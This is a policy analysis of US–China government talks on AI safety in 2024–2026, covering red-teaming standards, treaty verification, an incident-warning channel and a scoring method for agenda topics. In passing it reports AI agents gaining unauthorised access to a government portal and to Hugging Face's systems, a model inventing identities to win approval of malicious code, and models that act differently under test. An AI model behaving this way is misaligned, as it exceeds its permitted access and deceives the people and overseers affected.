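# Technical Topics for US–China AI Safety Talks: Red-Teaming Standards, Treaty Verification and Incident Warnings

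## The US–China talks on AI so far

The US and Chinese governments first held official talks on the risks of artificial intelligence in 2024 and resumed them after a gap of about two years. In September 2026 they set up a standing dialogue, which Washington calls the Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue and Beijing calls the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. They also agreed to open a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. Each side has published only a few sentences about all this, so most of the technical questions are still open: how to test a model, how to check that the other side is keeping a promise, and which events deserve a warning.

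### Basic concepts

The AI models these talks concern consist mainly of weights, a very large set of numbers that a computer uses to turn an input into an output. These numbers are set during training. A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of capability that currently exists. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it, for example by training it to stop refusing dangerous requests. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access, while others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A government can order a company to shut down a service, but nobody can recall weights after thousands of people have copied them.

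Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The Nvidia H200 is the most advanced chip that China can buy under licence, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). It performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training. Ten thousand H200s running for 100 days could in theory perform about 8.6 × 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.5 × 10²⁵ at a realistic 40% of full speed. Compute is one of the few inputs to AI that an outsider can hope to count, because it depends on how long the chips run and how many there are, and chips are physical objects.

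An evaluation is any structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. In red-teaming, which is one kind of evaluation, testers act as adversaries and try to make the model cause harm or break its rules. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Scott Singer (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, compares such testing to crash tests for cars before sale. He notes that the comparison fails in part because a car stays as it was when tested, whereas developers update models after release and users discover abilities that the testers missed. In both countries, AI tests are also new and mostly lack common standards.

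Verification means checking whether a party to an agreement is keeping it, using evidence that the other party can trust. Suppose both countries agreed to train no model above a certain amount of compute. China might declare that a large data centre only answers users' questions, and the United States would need a way to confirm this without seeing the model weights or the users' data. So far, neither government has announced an AI agreement that would need this kind of checking.

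An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's malfunction, misuse, theft or unexpected behaviour causes harm or nearly does. Definitions differ in important ways. Two cases from the summer of 2026 illustrate the range. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a ChinaTechNews.com news story, reports that in June an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal. In August it emerged that an Anthropic model had invented identities and contacted real people to persuade them to approve malicious code. A notification is a voluntary message from one government to another that an incident has occurred. It differs from reporting, which is a company's legal duty to its regulator.

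Diplomats call talks between governments Track 1 and talks between experts outside government Track 2. Only Track 1 talks can commit a state. The meetings below were all Track 1.

### Geneva and the nuclear statement, 2024

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed near San Francisco in November 2023 that their governments should talk about AI. The first round took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the White House National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese one.

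According to Singer, the American delegation brought technical experts and wanted to discuss the most extreme risks in detail. The Chinese delegation brought foreign-policy experts who wanted to get export controls lifted, the US rules that restrict sales of advanced chips to China. Singer concludes that the round "failed to deliver meaningful progress".

Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes the Chinese side somewhat differently. It lists the science ministry, the state planning agency, the internet regulator and the industry ministry as supporting agencies, so technical bodies did take part. By its account, Beijing seemed to treat the AI talks much as it had treated earlier climate talks, as a technical discussion that also served as a "cooperation pillar" of the whole relationship, while Washington saw a specialised channel for managing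 risk. The two accounts are compatible, since diplomats can do the talking even when a delegation includes technical ministries. On either account, the mismatch began before the talks, with the choice of topic and people.

The one concrete result of that period came six months later, in Lima on 16 November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included the point in their own accounts of the meeting, which makes this shared position better established than several later ones. It covers only the decision to use the weapons, not the AI systems that might inform that decision, such as those that analyse early-warning data, and it includes no procedure for checking compliance.

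How much the 2024 Geneva dialogue contributed to this is a matter of judgement. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter on AI safety in China, credits the dialogue with producing a later agreement, a more favourable view than Singer's. It describes what followed as a two-year freeze in direct engagement on AI safety.

### From Beijing to Washington, May to September 2026

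The freeze ended with Donald Trump's visit to Beijing on 13–15 May 2026. Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) noted that it was the first visit by a US president in nine years. Singer argued on the eve of the meeting that conditions had improved since Geneva. By then the Shanghai AI Lab had developed its own evaluations for extreme risks, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had said that its results resembled his company's. Singer proposed a narrow conversation that would begin with testing methods, such as how to structure a red team. Each side would keep private the prompts it uses to extract sensitive data and any specialist knowledge in fields like biology.

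In Beijing, the leaders made a more modest agreement to hold a dialogue. Bessent spoke of coming talks on "AI protocols" and ranked them among the three most important achievements of the visit. China confirmed the agreement on 19 May, when the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun, answering a question at a briefing, said that the presidents had "agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on artificial intelligence" (Malay Mail, 2026). The Chinese state news agency Xinhua also reported the briefing in *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Its report emphasizes developing AI and improving its governance, gives no date or agenda, and does not use the word "protocols".

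Unnamed sources gave details of the talks in July. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported that Bessent would lead the American delegation at talks in September, before Xi's visit to the United States. According to Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026), the talks would cover the risks of increasingly powerful frontier models and the tensions from competing over them.

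Those talks took place in New York on Sunday 20 September, during a round of trade negotiations. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese delegation, and Bessent led the American one with the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer. The official Chinese report, carried in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), covers AI in one sentence at the end. Four days later, China's commerce ministry described the session as the first dialogue on AI "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The earlier Geneva talks were held outside that mechanism.

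National security officials and diplomats led the 2024 Geneva round, but finance and trade officials are in charge in 2026. These officials have influence with their leaders and meet often. However, they are not red-teaming specialists, and the AI talks are now scheduled alongside tariff talks.

In New York, the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that count as threats to national security, as Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Trump and Xi took up the idea of a channel that same week, during Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Shortly before, both governments had dismissed fears about AI. Trump had called them a "sick conspiracy" to help China, and Chinese officials and state-backed media had accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of "fearmongering" to help the United States. On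 the Thursday of the visit, Xi told Trump that the two sides could continue the dialogue and together guard against the misuse of AI.

### Two descriptions of one agreement

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit came out late on Friday 25 September, and China's list of outcomes followed on Saturday. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes the AI passages from both documents, which match almost phrase for phrase. Both include a dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, a next exchange, and a bilateral communication channel for incidents. Officials very probably worked from one negotiated text and then changed a few words for their domestic audiences. After Geneva, by contrast, each government had issued its own account with its own complaints. The table compares the September passages with what Bessent told an audience in New York on 10 November.

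| | White House, 25 September | China, 26 September | Bessent, 10 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue | Dialogue on "superintelligence" |
| Status of the dialogue | Established | Agreed to establish | New, to advance in Shenzhen |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | Exchange views on risks and benefits | Guard against shared risks, prevent misunderstanding |
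| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 | Leaders' meeting in Shenzhen |
| Incident channel | Yes, for "SI incidents" | Yes, for "AI incidents" | Yes, for "serious incidents" |
| Testing before release | Not listed | Not listed | Exchange of best practices expected |
| Human control | Not listed | Not listed | Exchange of best practices expected |

The largest difference between the two governments' accounts seems to be the name for the technology. According to the White House, the two leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) also attributes this claim only to Washington, and China's English text uses "AI" throughout. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of 29 September announced that Trump had signed an executive order that day to replace the older term, so American officials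 will keep using the new one whichever term Chinese officials use.

The difference in names matters less for the technical work than it seems, except that it could mislead readers about what the channel covers. Researchers have long used "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than people at nearly everything. A reader who takes "SI incident" in that sense would conclude that the channel is for some future catastrophe. The White House uses the term for the whole technology, so an SI incident can also involve an ordinary chatbot. Any joint working paper needs to state that the two names mean the same thing.

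The scope is a more serious problem, because both passages describe an exchange of views, which a government can continue for years without testing a model. Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) covers the AI item in two sentences. It also reports, outside the eight outcomes, that the two militaries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. That military line has a separate purpose, and neither government has explained how it would relate to a channel for AI incidents.

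The two governments also described the result differently. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reported. Beijing called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). An American expert who proposes a binding common standard may therefore face opposition at home first. A Chinese delegation may reasonably expect to spend some of the talks on the benefits of AI.

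### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

The fullest public account of what the dialogue might work on is Bessent's speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations on 10 November. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters report, summarises it. Bessent expected the two sides to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement "firmly in command of this technology". These were expectations voiced by one side, but he described a third item, a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, as already agreed. Bessent also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries. In September, Trump had said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

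Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had reached an understanding on military AI. AsiaOne, which carried the Reuters story, quotes two versions of it from the same interview: "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first would cover a single drone's choice of a single target, while the second might cover only the order that starts a campaign.

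China's account of the meeting does not settle which version is right. In *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, a Xinhua report edited for Guangming Online (Xiong, 2026), Xi called for coordination against the security risks of AI and said that it must always remain under human control. That is a general principle, and the report does not mention model testing, the incident channel or any agreement on military decisions. In the same report, Trump asked for more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence". More than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the military understanding would work, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The 2024 nuclear statement is better documented, because both governments published it.

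On the Monday of the week of the meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese firms can rent computing power. Bessent told CNBC that having American labs in the lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Chinese negotiators in Geneva had wanted to discuss export controls, and they now have more reason to raise them.

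Bessent's three work areas have different levels of support on paper. The incident channel has the most, since it appears in both governments' texts. Both leaders support human control in general terms, but the military interpretation comes only from Bessent. Testing before release has the least support, because the only basis for it is an American official's expectation. A Chinese delegation could say in good faith that its government never agreed to discuss it.

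### What remains undecided

It is unclear whether the November exchange took place as the September texts suggested. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, described "an AI-specific dialogue scheduled for November", but Bessent said the dialogue would advance at the Shenzhen summit itself. By early December neither government appeared to have announced a separate round of expert talks. The leaders' meeting may have been the only exchange, or officials may have met without announcing it. The public record contains no agenda, list of participants or mention of a working group.

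The channel is in a similar state. Both September texts put it in the future, as something the two countries agreed to establish, and Bessent was still using that language in November. Three things are open:

- Who staffs it. Bessent's Treasury and He Lifeng's trade team negotiated the idea, but neither government has named the office that would send or receive a message.
- What triggers a message. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out at once that nobody knew which incidents would qualify. The American proposal in New York had a threshold, a threat to national security, and the published texts have none. The Australian portal case would probably count as an "AI incident" on a plain reading of the words, and might well fall short of the New York test.
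- What follows a message. Nothing published obliges the receiving side to reply, to investigate or to keep the contents confidential, and Berkowitz found it equally unclear what kind of notification each side would give.

The leaders' next chance to settle any of this is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, which would be their fourth meeting of 2026. Time for AI will be limited by trade issues, because the tariff cuts on some $30 billion of goods in each direction and the future of the trade truce still await final decisions. In Shenzhen the two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for what they call a constructive relationship of strategic stability. If the two governments include AI, the plan could give technical experts a mandate, with named agencies and a date for a first meeting.

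## Choosing the topics and the people

Technical experts mandated by the two governments will have few meetings and many possible subjects. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat who studied the question as a fellow at GovAI, a research centre on AI policy, expects the choices for the first round to have an outsized effect on everything after it. He advises starting with whatever is easiest to make progress on, perhaps with a working group on one or two narrow subjects.

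### A procedure for scoring agenda items

A delegation can compare candidate items by scoring each from 1 to 5 on three criteria:

- Value: how far joint work on the item would reduce a serious risk, beyond what each country could achieve alone.
- Feasibility: how likely official talks are to make real progress on it, given how often US–China talks fail.
- Exposure: what the work could give away. Dangerous capabilities, secrets and openings for sabotage each get a separate score, and 5 is the worst.

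An item's score should be its value multiplied by its feasibility, because feasibility is roughly a probability. An item with value 5 and feasibility 1 then scores 5, while one with 3 and 3 scores 9. Adding the two numbers would give both items a score of 6.

Exposure works better as a limit, because useful work on the other agenda items does not make up for leaking weapons knowledge. A delegation should therefore narrow or drop any item that gets a 4 or 5 on any of the three exposure scores, however well it does otherwise.

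Each item should name an activity and a product, such as a ten-page comparison of how each side documents its tests. "Red-teaming" alone is too vague to score, because it could mean anything from comparing organisation charts to swapping prompts that extract weapons instructions. Several people should score each item separately before discussing it, because a wide spread in scores usually means they understood the item differently. If an item fails on exposure, they should rewrite it more narrowly and score it again.

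The two delegations can usefully exchange their value and feasibility scores. They should keep their exposure scores private, because the other side could learn from a 5 for secrets where the secrets are.

### Evidence on value and feasibility

Shortly before the September 2026 summit, Kimmel polled seven former US officials who had taken part in official talks with China under Obama, Trump or Biden, and six people involved in Track 2 work on AI safety. All 13 rated twelve possible topics from 1 to 5 on each of the first two criteria, value and feasibility.

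Both groups thought cooperation valuable, but they disagreed about what is possible. The former officials rated only two topics above 50% for feasibility. One was nuclear risk, where the 2024 statement already exists, and the other was the use of new AI models to find and close security holes in open-source software. The Track 2 group was more optimistic on nearly every topic. When Kimmel combined value and feasibility, four topics led:

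- AI models that help people make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
- biosecurity controls on models
- risks from non-state actors, such as terrorists and criminals
- a renewed discussion of nuclear risk

A poll of 13 people can't show much about the exact order of topics. Suppose the seven officials' ratings of a topic average 3.0 and typically differ from that average by one point. Even if the seven were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 2.1 to 3.9, almost half the scale. If one official changed a rating from 2 to 5, the average would move by 0.4. The sample was not random, because Kimmel found the participants through his professional contacts and referrals, and the officials were all American. The poll is better evidence for the gap between the two groups, which appeared on nearly every topic and fits their experience, since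 people who have watched talks collapse expect less of the next ones.

Public documents provide another kind of evidence on feasibility. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared 30 Chinese and 14 American documents from governments, companies and legal scholars. Researchers read them line by line in the original languages and sorted 430 passages by the risk or policy they discussed. Two co-authors then independently judged how far the two countries agreed on each subject and resolved their differences by discussion.

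They found strong overlap on two risks, unreliable systems and users' lack of information about the systems they use. Overlap was also strong on two policies, using AI to improve safety and consulting a range of interested groups. It was moderate for dangerous capabilities, weak cybersecurity, model evaluations, red-teaming and outside audits. It was weak for privacy, liability, disclosure of information and controls on inputs such as computing power, so talks that open with chips would start from little common ground.

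Moderate overlap can hide a serious misunderstanding. A safety benchmark from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-linked research institute, grouped hazardous chemicals with gambling and pornography under "content security" and tested whether a model produces forbidden text. American evaluations test whether a model makes it easier to build a weapon than a search engine does. A Chinese and an American expert could therefore both say truthfully that they test for chemical risks while describing different tests.

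This evidence is already dated, because the team collected its documents in April 2024. For the American side, it relied heavily on a Biden executive order that Trump has since rescinded. In 2024 a Chinese standards committee removed a reference to chemical and biological weapons from a draft safety standard. But by September 2025 it had issued a framework that explicitly covers the use of AI for such weapons and the loss of human control over AI, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Anyone scoring feasibility now should repeat the comparison with the 2026 documents.

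### Evidence on exposure

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines what cooperation might give away, which neither of those studies did. It identifies four dangers: joint work could advance AI capabilities everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, reveal sensitive information, or give someone a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software. The capabilities score in the procedure above combines the first two. The paper assesses four areas of research against these dangers. It supports its arguments with historical cases but includes no measurements.

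Verification research and the writing of shared protocols were the two areas found to be less risky. Verification research is less risky because it usually confirms something that a system's owner already knows. For example, a method for proving how much compute a training run used does not improve the model. Shared protocols, including definitions of an AI incident, are less risky because they mostly record what both sides already understand.

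Shared infrastructure and evaluations were more sensitive topics. Elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full ability during a test, shows why. Testers found that models did much better on many tasks when told to "think step by step". The same instruction improves a model in ordinary use, and some developers have since built it into their products. An expert who explains elicitation techniques may therefore also help the other side build better models.

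Rivals have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. The early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing anything about the weapons.

Kimmel's respondents favoured weapons misuse and non-state actors as topics, and Siddiqui and colleagues recommended much the same agenda for official talks. The topic also has support in China. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026), deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, calls misuse by non-state actors perhaps the most promising area. But Bucknall and colleagues single out tests of weapons-related abilities as work that could leak national security information. The most attractive topic is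 therefore also one of the most likely to expose secrets, and officials would have to discuss which dangers to test for, and what level should cause concern, without exchanging the tests.

The agreement is also weaker evidence than three independent confirmations would be, because Saad Siddiqui was a lead author of both papers and Kimmel took some of his twelve topics from the earlier comparison of documents.

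### A worked example: three candidate items

The table applies the procedure to red-teaming methods, chip inspection and incident warnings, each in a broad and a narrow version. The scores are illustrative, and a real delegation would replace them with its own.

| Item | Value | Feasibility | Product | Capabilities | Secrets | Sabotage | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming, broad: exchange weapons-related prompts and elicitation techniques | 5 | 2 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 2 | Too exposed |
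| Red-teaming, narrow: compare how each side organises, records and reports its tests | 3 | 3 | 9 | 1 | 2 | 1 | Propose |
| Chip inspection, broad: visit working data centres | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 4 | Too exposed |
| Chip inspection, narrow: joint research on inspection methods, using test hardware | 3 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Start in Track 2 |
| Incident warnings, broad: send full technical details of what went wrong | 5 | 2 | 10 | 4 | 4 | 2 | Too exposed |
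| Incident warnings, narrow: send a short notice of what happened and who may be affected | 4 | 4 | 16 | 1 | 2 | 2 | Propose first |

The red-teaming scores show why exposure needs its own limit. The broad version has a higher product of value and feasibility than the narrow one, so a delegation that considered only those two factors would choose it. The narrow version gets a middling 3 for feasibility. Bessent is the only official who has put testing on the agenda, but *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that Cai Cuihong of Fudan University named evaluation methods and red-teaming among the subjects for mutual exchange.

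Bucknall and colleagues rated verification research favourably, but chip inspection scores badly here because it involves using a verification method rather than researching one. Inspectors inside a working data centre could learn about its hardware, weak points and security systems. A count of chips in China would also help American officials see which ones had arrived despite export controls, which gives Beijing a good reason to refuse. Joint research on test hardware avoids most of these problems. It still scores a 3 for sabotage, because a partner could build in a hidden flaw and later use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying outsiders who find flaws.

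Incident warnings come first mainly because both governments have already agreed to a channel. They can also start small. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, proposed "selective sharing" at a Brookings event in October, reported in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). The two sides would begin with limited information about incidents of concern, some of it already public, before negotiating what each must disclose. The feasibility score of 4 depends on someone answering the message, which past experience with US–China hotlines does not guarantee.

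A delegation should also check how easily the ranking changes. Incident warnings stay first if any single score in the table moves by one point. Red-teaming's second place is less secure, because a one-point drop in its value or feasibility score could tie it with chip research.

### Who should take part

In both countries, the people who can test an advanced model are generally not the people who can make commitments. Asia Society calls this the "expertise-authority gap" and considers it a more immediate obstacle than mistrust. The choice of participants is meant to close this gap for a few days at a time.

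The talks need diplomats and senior officials because only they can speak for a government. They also know how such talks break down. In 2015, for example, the two countries promised not to "knowingly support" the theft of trade secrets by hacking, but the promise soon became unenforceable because neither trusted the other to judge intent. An experienced negotiator would look for that kind of wording in an AI text. But diplomats cannot do the work alone. China's foreign ministry lacks the rank to direct the ministries that run AI policy, and Bessent's staff at the Treasury is small. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends that each delegation pair senior officials with technical experts to avoid another mismatch like the one in Geneva.

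The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the obvious American choice among technical agencies. It has agreements to test models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI, and it has the most testing expertise in the US government, but it has no power to stop a release. Its political position is insecure. In April 2026 the White House removed its new head after four days because he had worked for Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly told it to stop publishing evaluations for a time. The National Nuclear Security Administration has more direct experience with nuclear risks, having assessed Anthropic's models in a top-secret setting since April 2024.

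CAISI has no exact Chinese counterpart. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a network of institutions and does not test models itself, though several members do, including CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Another member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on the US Entity List of organisations subject to export restrictions, so its presence would be awkward. The two sides would do better to match people by what they do than by their institutions. For the narrow red-teaming item, that could mean testers from CAISI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, each accompanied by an official who can say what may be shared outside the meeting.

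Companies know the most about how the models work, and they will often be the first to see an incident. But they also have products to sell and secrets to protect, so they probably should not have a seat in the delegation. Kimmel suggests asking for public comments before the talks, as Washington did for its planned Board of Trade with China. He would ask, for instance, which safety work is bound to be less successful without the other government, and which testing practices companies already support. Siddiqui and colleagues would give companies some topics of their own, such as labelling AI-generated content, and leave the reliability of commercial products to standards bodies.

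Independent scientists can discuss uncomfortable possibilities without committing their governments to anything. They also provide continuity, since the official channel opened in Geneva did not survive the change of US administration. Asia Society advises watching whether Beijing includes Zeng Yi, who heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and has served on a UN advisory body. His presence would indicate that China wants a technical discussion.

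Taking part carries risks for these scientists. Xiao asks for safe places to meet, online or in third countries, and for assurance that researchers who join in good faith will not have trouble travelling afterwards. The two governments could easily give this assurance by stating in writing that attending a named meeting will not count against anyone in a visa decision.

### What Track 2 work has supplied

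Unofficial talks continued while official ones were frozen. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that connects Chinese and Western safety communities, counts 12 such dialogues between China and the West, according to Kimmel.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) have produced the best-known statements, and *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) quotes several passages from them. In 2023, after a meeting at Ditchley Park in England, participants called for coordinated global action on safety research and governance. They also asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. The 2024 statement warned that unsafe AI might pose "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes".

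The statement from the 2024 Beijing meeting is more useful to negotiators because it names red lines that no AI system should cross, including copying itself without human approval and deceiving regulators. Two senior Chinese computer scientists, Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin, were among those who signed the red-lines statements, alongside Western colleagues. Siddiqui and colleagues think this suggests that the governments could agree on which dangers to test for and where the critical thresholds lie. Participants at a later meeting in Venice identified verification research as an area for cooperation.

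None of this binds a state, and people who choose to attend a safety dialogue are more worried about AI than the average official. Kimmel's poll suggests they are also more hopeful about diplomacy. The statements are most useful as draft language that prominent scientists in both countries have already accepted. For example, a government expert who needs a definition of self-replication could start with them.

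Governments have so far made little use of this work. Asia Society observes that US officials, including those at CAISI, have not engaged seriously with China's AI safety community. Xiao considers the remaining obstacles more political than technical.

### Delay, and chips for safety

American critics worry that Beijing gains from talks that produce no results. They argue that long negotiations preserve the status quo and that China has little incentive to give anything up. Kimmel, who reports this argument, adds that both governments may want to talk without acting, either to fill out a summit document or to look responsible.

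One reply is that even empty talks provide information. Jeannette Chu, who was the export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, made this case in July. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes her as saying that talking is "how we get visibility into where China is going". She also mentioned understanding and exploiting China's vulnerabilities. That may persuade sceptics in Washington, but it gives Chinese officials who read it a reason to stay silent.

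A better protection is to make delay easy to see and limit the harm it does. Each item can have a product and a due date, so both sides will know the work is late if two meetings pass without the ten-page comparison. Neither government has to postpone its own safety measures while the talks continue.

A related fear is that China will offer safety measures in return for advanced chips. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, rejects this trade because making AI safe takes sustained effort, and a government that regards it as a concession will do it half-heartedly. If Chinese officials want only that trade, he writes, the Americans should walk away. MacCarthy and Schonander would also keep export controls out of the talks, and they argue that Washington, for its part, should not use safety discussions to hold back Chinese models.

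This separation is hard to keep. Kimmel argues that export controls belong in the economic channels that already deal with them, but the September AI session took place inside one of those channels. An AI working group with its own chair and meeting days would help.

Chips may also be a weaker bargaining tool than either side assumes. Bessent said in November that China had placed "a paucity of orders" for the H200 as it tries to develop its own chips, according to AsiaOne. He has an interest in playing down demand, but if he is right, offering China permission to buy H200s would win few concessions.

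### The copying accusations and the fear of containment

On 8 September 2026, less than three weeks before the leaders set up the dialogue, several US agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models by distillation. Distillation means training one model on another's answers so that it gains some of the other's abilities at lower cost. The New Indian Express' *Washington accuses Chinese AI firms of 'systematic' theft from US rivals* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, which allegedly used millions of exchanges with American models.

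China's commerce ministry replied the next day that distillation is a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). It accused Washington of double standards and threatened countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese firms.

U.S. agencies have accused six Chinese AI firms of model distillation, and Anthropic separately blamed seven laboratories in China for campaigns against its Claude models. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that these disclosures do not show how much of China's progress depends on copying. Daily Maverick's *US accuses Chinese AI firms of 'malicious' copying of AI technology* (2026), a Reuters story, said the U.S. accusation might complicate the coming summit, but the two leaders still agreed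 on a dialogue there.

For technical experts, the dispute matters most when one side asks for access to the other's models. A tester who sends an American model thousands of questions and keeps the answers collects the same kind of data that distillation requires. Chinese researchers argue that a serious safety assessment needs access to the system, but officials in Washington can easily take this as a request for technology. Amodei of Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank access to Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. The first agenda items should therefore be ones that don't require this access, such as the narrow ones in the table. Trade officials and courts should handle the accusations.

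Some of the accused firms are also useful safety partners. Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, signed the safety commitments that companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit. During a test, an OpenAI agent reportedly broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an open model from Z.ai helped contain it, according to Xiao. Barring these firms from every exchange would exclude much of China's practical experience.

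Some in China suspect that "safety" is a polite word for containment. Cai accepts cooperation on red-teaming and incidents but not frameworks that the United States alone defines. "AI security should not become an all-purpose justification for securitizing civilian AI," she wrote, and she extended the point to open-source models and scientific exchange. Xiao says American policy is contradictory because Washington wants to discuss shared risks with China while expanding sanctions and export controls against it.

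The suspicion has some basis. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, has written that safety agreements should probably place some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. The two countries also distrust each other's products. China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Claude, and Alibaba banned its staff from using the model.

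Reciprocity might change more minds than a declaration of good intentions, because it is easy to check. The American delegation would ask only for things that it will also provide, and the two sides would write the definitions together. MacCarthy and Schonander advise against pressing China to restrict its open-weight models, since the United States encourages such models at home. They would instead have the two sides discuss how to make the models safer, which is an unsolved technical problem. Xiao also asks both governments to avoid new sanctions immediately before a round of talks. The United States did the opposite when it announced its November chip restrictions in the same week as the Shenzhen meeting.

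### Improving safety in parallel

Sheehan, who works at the Carnegie Endowment, has proposed "AI safety in parallel", which requires no common commitments. Each country would improve the safety of its own systems for its own reasons. In the talks, the two sides would exchange warnings and testing practices, and learn how seriously the other takes a danger. He regards a binding agreement as a bonus.

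The approach does not require trust. If Chinese officials claim to test for a certain risk, the Americans can often tell from an hour of detailed questions whether those officials have thought about the problem, even without believing the claim. Sheehan describes this as confidence in the other side's understanding, as distinct from its intentions. He argues that without such contact, each government will assume that the other has abandoned safety to win the race.

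He would decide what to share by weighing how much safer a technique makes a model against how much more capable it makes it. If a technique makes a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, he would probably want even an adversary to have it. Nobody can measure either number that exactly, but the comparison is useful for scoring exposure. Sheehan also expects each side to learn from the other, because China has four years of experience with compulsory registration and testing of models. At the October event he said technical exchange could help with measuring the risk that humans lose control of a system and with testing models that behave differently once they recognise a test.

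Parallel action suits red-teaming methods and incident warnings, since neither depends on a promise of restraint. It offers little for chip inspection, because there is nothing to inspect until somebody has accepted a limit. It also does not help when safety measures would put a company at a competitive disadvantage. A company that would delay a powerful model only if its foreign rival did the same gains nothing from hearing about the rival's test procedures. Sheehan concedes that his approach may be insufficient, depending on how the technology develops.

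### Global governance and the Manchester Compact

The parallel approach also answers the objection to global governance from Kratsios, the White House science adviser, because exchanging testing practices creates no rules or institutions. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that on 19 November in Shenzhen, Trump also opposed global AI rules. James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, thinks arms control is the wrong model at this stage, partly because the necessary data do not exist. He recommends standards, principles and guidelines.

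Chinese participants may want to involve more countries. Beijing promotes its own World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai, and Cai insists that AI governance must not become a closed club of a few powers. An American delegation can accept that other countries will read and copy a bilateral document and still decline to negotiate it with them.

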